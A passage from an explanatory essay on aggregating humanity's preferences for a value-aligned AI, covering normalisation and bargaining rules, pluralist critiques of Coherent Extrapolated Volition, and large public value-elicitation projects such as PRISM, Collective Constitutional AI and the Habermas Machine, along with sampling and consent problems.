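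The other rule scales everyone's numbers to have the same variance, which measures how spread out all of a person's numbers are. Ann's variance is about 0.177 and Bob's is 0.25. To make both equal to 1, we divide each person's numbers by the square root of their variance, which multiplies Ann's by about 2.38 and Bob's by 2. The theatre then wins. Ann gains influence because she cares a lot about one option and is almost indifferent among the rest.

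Both rules sound fair, and we can't work out which to use from Ann's and Bob's preferences. The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. If we remove the car park and equalise the variances again, the library gets 2.34 and the theatre 2.22, so the library wins. Equalising ranges has a similar weakness, because including an option that Ann finds far worse than the rest shrinks the differences between her other options. An AI choosing for all of humanity would have to decide which possible futures belong on the list.

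### Would you rather be Ann or Bob?

We seem able to compare some gains and losses between people. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of Donald, who donates $5 so that a child can have a mosquito net. He surely loses less than the child can expect to gain. But if a person's good depends only on their preferences, it is hard to say what makes this true, because Donald and the child each have a separate preference ranking. Measuring preferences in money doesn't solve the problem, since it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor.

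One attempt to solve it, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, uses extended preferences. Suppose Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena might also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Such a preference compares one person's situation with another's. Greaves and Lederman argue that these preferences make sense even though Makena can never be Laurence, because people often prefer things they know will not happen.

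Greaves and Lederman nevertheless think the approach fails. Harsanyi believed that everyone's extended preferences would converge with enough information and rational thought, but they see no reason to expect this. If Makena and Laurence would each rather be themselves, someone has to combine their extended preferences, which is much like the original problem. The approach also leads to one of three unwelcome results: it overrides people's preferences about their own lives, it leaves a great many comparisons without an answer, or it makes the link between preferences and a person's good very strange.

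An AI could still ask Fred's extrapolated self whether he would rather be Ann with a theatre or Bob with a library. To answer well, he would need the kind of full information that Shemmer doubts anyone could have.

### Bargaining and the random dictator

The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining solution that avoids comparing one person's utilities with another's. It selects the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains, where each person's gain is measured against what they would get if there were no agreement. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every outcome, so the choice stays the same.

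Suppose the building becomes a car park if Ann and Bob can't agree. The library gives Ann a gain of 0.1 and Bob a gain of 1, so the product of their gains is 0.1. Every other option has a product of 0. They could do better with a lottery that gives the theatre a 4/9 chance and the library a 5/9 chance. Ann's expected gain is then 0.5 and Bob's is about 0.56, which raises the product to about 0.28.

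But the answer depends on the baseline, which is what happens if there is no agreement. If Ann owns the building and can turn it into a theatre without Bob's consent, she can already get what she wants most, and Bob has nothing to offer her. Choosing a baseline therefore brings us back to the new dictator, who must decide whether to start from equal shares or from what people already have.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom designed his parliamentary model for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, but it has also been suggested for CEV. Delegates have limited influence and can use most of it on the issues they care about most. In the original version, if the delegates do not agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a serious problem with this apparently fair arrangement, and Yudkowsky described the problem on Arbital in 2023.

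Suppose 99% of people want a good future, which is worth 1 point to them, while a future in which they get nothing is worth 0. The other 1% sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, which is worth −100 points to the people in it. If the talks fail, the 99% can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

This is worse than getting nothing, so the 99% would rather let the cruel minority have all the world's resources, as long as it creates no hell. How much they would give up depends on how the bargaining works, but they start from a very weak position. The expected value falls below zero once the cruel group exceeds 1 in 101 people, or about 0.99%. If hell were a thousand times as bad as the good future is good, the threshold would be 1 in 1,001.

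The AI could ignore people who were only bluffing, but these people really do want to create a hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliable enough to implement CEV.

Under the coherence rule, the strong opposition of 99% would block the hell. Bargaining could also start from a baseline in which the AI does nothing, so that the cruel group gains no power if talks fail. But that baseline favours people who are already rich or powerful, and if everyone has a veto, the majority may still have to make concessions to the cruel group to get its agreement.

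### Doing without one combined answer

These difficulties are less serious if people can live well together without agreeing on a single answer. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) points out that an aligned AI does not have to resolve every disagreement. If two people each want an apple and there are two apples, they have no conflict. With enough resources, groups that disagree about how to live could each have what they want.

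Sarma accepts that scarcity may make conflict unavoidable. The Arbital reader who objected to equal weights made the stronger point that many people care about what happens beyond their own lives. If Ann wants nobody to keep animals in cages and Bob wants to run a zoo, giving each of them a planet won't satisfy Ann. Abundance would remove many ordinary conflicts but leave some of the most serious moral ones.

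Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, criticise the idea that people's better selves share a hidden goal, and cite Yudkowsky as an example. They think societies work despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because people have ways to prevent and settle conflicts. These include shared standards of appropriate behaviour, which people enforce by showing approval or disapproval. The standards depend on the setting, so a family's differ from an office's. An AI could follow the standards of each setting without knowing what humanity as a whole wants. Trying to align it with a common goal might lead one group to impose its values on others.

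The best reply is that standards of appropriateness can also keep bad behaviour stable, as Leibo and colleagues concede. Slave-owning societies had detailed rules about how to treat slaves, and an AI that followed them would have helped to preserve slavery. We need some standard besides local approval, such as people's idealised preferences, to say which rules it should have rejected. It is also unclear whether social disapproval would restrain an AI much more powerful than the people who disapprove.

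In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish while each person or community decides what flourishing means. They also want many separate bodies to oversee AI, so that no single institution controls its values. They recognise that an AI meant to improve people's lives could become paternalistic, and their safeguard is consent. For example, someone might authorise an AI to help them follow their long-term goals when these conflict with what they want at the moment.

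This works well for the smoker who asks for help to stop, though the AI must still make a short extrapolation to judge which of his wishes reflects his long-term goals. Consent also doesn't settle conflicts between people. If Fred chooses an AI to help him harm Steve, someone has to overrule him, and the many overseers may disagree about when to do that.

Yudkowsky considered a version in which the AI follows each individual's volition. He objected that a collective process can later decide to give people separate control, but a system built on individual control could not turn itself into a collective one. With individual control, the designers would also have to get the rules for handling conflicts right at the first attempt. He gave the example of a baby, whose own wishes at six months might not include growing into an adult. His argument has some force, but it assumes that the collective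 stage would go well enough for people to reach the point of choosing individual control. If 80% voted to take away the rights of the other 20%, they might never reach it.

Other critics would limit what any group can choose. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that even coherent and widely accepted preferences can lead societies into corruption or collapse. They would train AI to be competent, within fixed requirements to be accurate, honest and lawful. Communities could then choose among values that respect these limits. An AI might help with a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but would refuse to invent a customer's testimonial. They also doubt the negotiated standards that Tan and colleagues propose, because people who reject honesty or the rule of law might negotiate those limits away.

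Their proposal avoids many of the problems of adding up preferences. But they defend the limits by saying that people aspire to them when reflecting on the AI they would want, which is itself a claim about idealised preferences. They would have to show that people in different societies come to support these limits after reflection. The limits also give little guidance on how to divide resources or whether animals count, and some fixed requirements may be wrong. Yudkowsky guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights for an AI to enforce, at least three would be wrong. People can correct such mistakes later only if the AI lets them change its rules.

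## Attempts to collect values from large populations

Researchers and AI companies have run projects that asked from a thousand to more than a million people how AI systems should behave, but none used a random sample of the world's population. Most of the projects recorded people's immediate answers, and those that included discussion held sessions of about an hour.

### Forty million quick decisions

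The largest project is the Moral Machine, a website about accidents involving self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions collected in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw up to 13 dilemmas in which the car could spare one group or another. The groups differed in features such as size, age, and whether they were people or pets, or passengers or pedestrians. Awad and colleagues found three main clusters of countries with different moral preferences.

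Visitors chose to take part, so they were not a random sample of any country. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, a later analysis, counted 1.3 million respondents but could use only 51,122, about 4%, after excluding people who skipped a dilemma or answered more than once. It measured how often each person's choices followed or broke certain moral principles. Thirteen quick decisions can suggest that someone tends to save the young, but they don't show whether that person would still do so after thinking about it.

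### Choosing between chatbot answers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who were recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first said what they wanted from AI systems. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many of them about the participants' values or controversial topics, and rated the answers. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £16,000 for the whole group.

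People mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their values, with ratings that averaged 54 and varied widely. The qualities they called important in the survey were only weakly related to their later reasons for preferring particular answers. Kirk and colleagues think the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. An AI could reach different conclusions about a person depending on whether it relied on the survey or the conversations.

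The answers on offer also limit what researchers can learn. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but can choose only between an apple and a banana. The team, mostly from Meta, used the polling company YouGov to recruit 15,000 people representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose between four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Three of the four were model-generated and curated by hand to reflect religious or secular values, for instance, or to emphasise security or self-expression.

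People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons that developers can use to train models.

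### Turning public opinion into rules for an AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to help write another constitution. A survey company chose participants to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data.

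Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They contributed 1,127 statements, and moderators removed duplicates, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not meet, which left 275. The software then sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose two-thirds of voters are in the larger group, and a statement has the support of 95% of them but only 40% of the smaller group. About 77% of all voters agree with it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. The constitution included only statements scoring above roughly 0.72, so this one would be left out.

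This protects a minority, much as CEV's coherence rule is meant to, but it becomes very strict when there are many groups. With ten groups, a statement would need about 97% support in each to reach 0.72. A worldwide version might therefore accept very few statements, and the number would depend on how the software divided people into groups.

Huang and colleagues trained an experimental model on the public's constitution and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and did equally well at language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

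OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project more clearly linked to products in use. The company's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a framework for training and evaluation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of at least five requests and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English. An AI system then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

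OpenAI adopted some changes for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its staff weighed the public's preferences against safety policy and practical limits. They did not ask participants whether the final changes matched what the participants had meant. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case separately, without considering how principles might conflict, and that future work should give people more time to deliberate.

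The *Global Dialogues* run by the Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on the public constitution, include more discussion. The organisation recruits people through Prolific for online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, and it says one round included 1,000 people from around 70 countries. According to Agnew, its research director, nearly one in five people found it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI, and more than one in ten would consider it themselves if AI became advanced enough. The organisation wants the results to influence AI developers and policy.

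### The Habermas Machine

The most thorough experiment with AI-assisted discussion is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking directly. Each question took about 15 minutes:

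1. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion.
2. One language model wrote several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the statements, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The members ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote new statements that took account of the criticisms, and the members voted again.

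The simulated election predicts what each person would accept and combines the predictions, as CEV would need to do on a larger scale. In this study, participants could check the result, and they preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a cash incentive, so we cannot infer how the system compares with professionals.

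Groups also became less divided after discussion. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set the proportion of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not change. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of about 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in its revised ones, so the machine did not simply side with the majority.

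The team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. These views are more considered than the answers to an ordinary survey. But participants heard no expert testimony, the system did not check facts, and the researchers measured opinions straight afterwards. The changes might fade, as those after the weekend in Dallas mostly did.

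MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an objection by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, without understanding design choices such as how it combines rankings. Only the original team has replicated the results so far. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to make such a system fair and use it with larger groups, but relies on the 2024 experiments.

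The projects compare as follows:

| Project | Participants | Kind of view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Over a million website visitors | Present | Published research |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid online participants | Present | Public dataset |
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 people in five countries | Present | Research behind a public dataset |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Present | Experimental model |
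| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Present, with reasons | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people in one round | Partly considered | Published findings |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 people in the UK | Partly considered | Experimental mediator |

Fishkin, who developed Deliberative Polling, argues that it is hard to combine mass participation, equal influence and careful thought. The Habermas Machine might make this easier, but Tessler and colleagues tested it only on groups of about five. They think a newer language model could read a thousand opinions at once. Dividing 8.3 billion people into groups of a thousand would still produce 8.3 million group statements, which would take several more rounds to merge. A view held by one person in a thousand would appear about once in each group and could easily disappear in the first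 round.

### Does everyone have to be measured?

To estimate how many people hold a view, an AI needs only a random sample. If the true share is *p* and the acceptable error is *e*, the number of people needed for 95% confidence is about

*n* = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*<sup>2</sup>.

The required sample size, *n*, is largest when opinion is evenly split (*p* = 0.5). With a margin of error *e* = 0.01, *n* is then about 9,600. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of that size would be enough for Belgium or for the whole world.

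Small groups are difficult to survey through random sampling. A group that makes up 0.1% of humanity has 8.3 million members, but a random sample of 10,000 people will include only about ten of them. An estimate of opinion within the group could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points. Researchers would need a random sample of about 9.6 million people to include 9,600 members. Surveying the group separately would be much cheaper, but researchers would have to know that it exists and how to find its members.

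A sample can also miss strong objections. If a plan would ruin the life of one person in 100,000, or 83,000 people worldwide, a sample of 9,600 has about a 91% chance of including none of them. CEV is supposed to let a few people's strong wishes outweigh many people's weak ones, but an AI cannot do this if it doesn't know about the strong wishes.

Someone might also object that each person should be counted individually, even if a sample would give the same answer. One reply is that random selection, like jury selection, treats everyone equally because each person has the same chance of being chosen, about one in 860,000 for a worldwide sample of 9,600. This reply seems reasonable when humanity needs a single decision, such as how much to change the atmosphere. It is less convincing when an AI is deciding how to treat one patient, because a sample of other people cannot show what that patient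 wants.

An AI could use a sample of the population for shared decisions, ask people individually about their own lives, and let anyone object to a plan that affects them. This would take far less data than modelling everyone in detail, but it would work badly for people who cannot be reached or cannot object.

### Who is missing

The sampling formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to take part, which was not true of any of these projects. Suppose a quarter of humanity is offline, and 40% of those people support a proposal, compared with 60% of everyone else. The true figure is 55%, but an online survey would give 60% even with 40 million participants, so it would usually be less accurate than a random sample of 400 people drawn from all of humanity.

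Language barriers also exclude many people. PRISM and OpenAI's project both required English, and the Moral Machine offered ten languages. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 36 languages and 21 countries representing 63% of the world's population. But people speak about 7,000 languages, and many of these have little written text for a language model to learn from.

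People who distrust AI may also decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. A project that uses AI to collect people's wishes could therefore underestimate opposition to AI.

Better recruitment would not capture the values of some groups, such as small children. PRISM admitted only adults, and two-year-olds have no opinion about most of what an AI might do. Yudkowsky includes small children among the people whose wishes the AI would extrapolate, so it would have to work out what they would want after growing up. What they would want depends partly on who brings them up, and the AI could influence that.

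People with advanced dementia once had opinions on many subjects, and may have left letters or other records. But a woman might write at 60 that she would not want to live with dementia, then have it at 80 and seem to enjoy her days. An AI would have to decide whether to follow what she wrote or how she feels now, and more data about her would not settle the question.

Groups that avoid contact with the outside world are the hardest case. Researchers cannot ask them anything without ending their isolation, which could expose them to diseases they have no immunity to. Their avoidance of outsiders is good evidence that they want to be left alone, at least for now, but weak evidence of what they would want if they knew about medicine or AI.

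### Language models as stand-ins

A language model could try to answer for people whom researchers cannot reach, but Community Alignment gives reason for caution. It found that the models' usual answers left out values that are common even in the five countries surveyed. The models could give more traditional answers when researchers asked for diversity, but those answers are not necessarily what a particular religious community would say. In Peng and colleagues' tests, digital twins were also less accurate for poorer and less educated people, who are more likely to be missing from online surveys.

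*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests whether language models can replace people who had answered a workplace survey. The researchers gave the model 11 facts about each person, such as age, education and job, but none of the person's answers. They also examined how the answers were related. Among the real employees, those with better attitudes tended to be more engaged, and those who were more engaged tended to perform better. Simulated answers can each look reasonable and still get such relationships wrong, and the study judges them plausible but not valid. An AI that relied on them might misunderstand why a group wants something and so help the group in the wrong way.

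*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take up so much of participants' time. This could let far more people take part, but the representatives would have to disagree as much as the people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that, in tests based on 100 real groups, the models disagreed less than the people did. Overstating consensus would be especially harmful for CEV, because the AI would act where it wrongly believed people's wishes cohere.

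Researchers can check a model that stands in for people only against those they can survey. They could withhold all the data from one such group, ask the model to answer for its members and compare its answers with theirs. A close match would give some support to using the model for similar groups, but not for people who have had no contact with the world that its training data describe.

### Consent to a universal scan

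Participants in PRISM gave informed consent to a survey and some conversations, and could understand roughly what they would reveal. Informed consent to a brain scan for inferring idealised preferences would be harder to give. Fred might agree to a scan without knowing that it could expose his hatred of Steve, or that someone planned to simulate fifty years of his life. Scanning his brain in enough detail to map its connections would also kill him.

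Removing names protects people in most surveys, but an AI that is supposed to act on Fred's preferences has to identify which record is his. Fred might also ask the project to delete his data. The project could easily delete the recording, but removing its influence from a model trained on millions of people would be much harder, and the AI might already have acted on what the model learned from it.

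A law that required informed consent from each person scanned would allow a volunteer programme but forbid a compulsory scan of all humanity. If 5% of people refused, about 415 million would be missing from the data, and they would probably differ from the volunteers in how much they trust AI. Parents or guardians might consent for small children and people with advanced dementia, but nobody could obtain informed consent from an uncontacted group. If the law also restricted brain data to the purpose people gave it for, researchers could not reuse old medical scans to infer what patients would want from an AI.

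People who refused a brain scan would still be affected by the programme. An AI could use the volunteers' data to estimate what similar people who had refused want. Those people would have kept their brain data private but lost control over what the AI concluded about them. Without such estimates, their wishes would be left out entirely. A fairer arrangement would let people refuse a scan and still state their wishes in another way, such as an interview or a vote.
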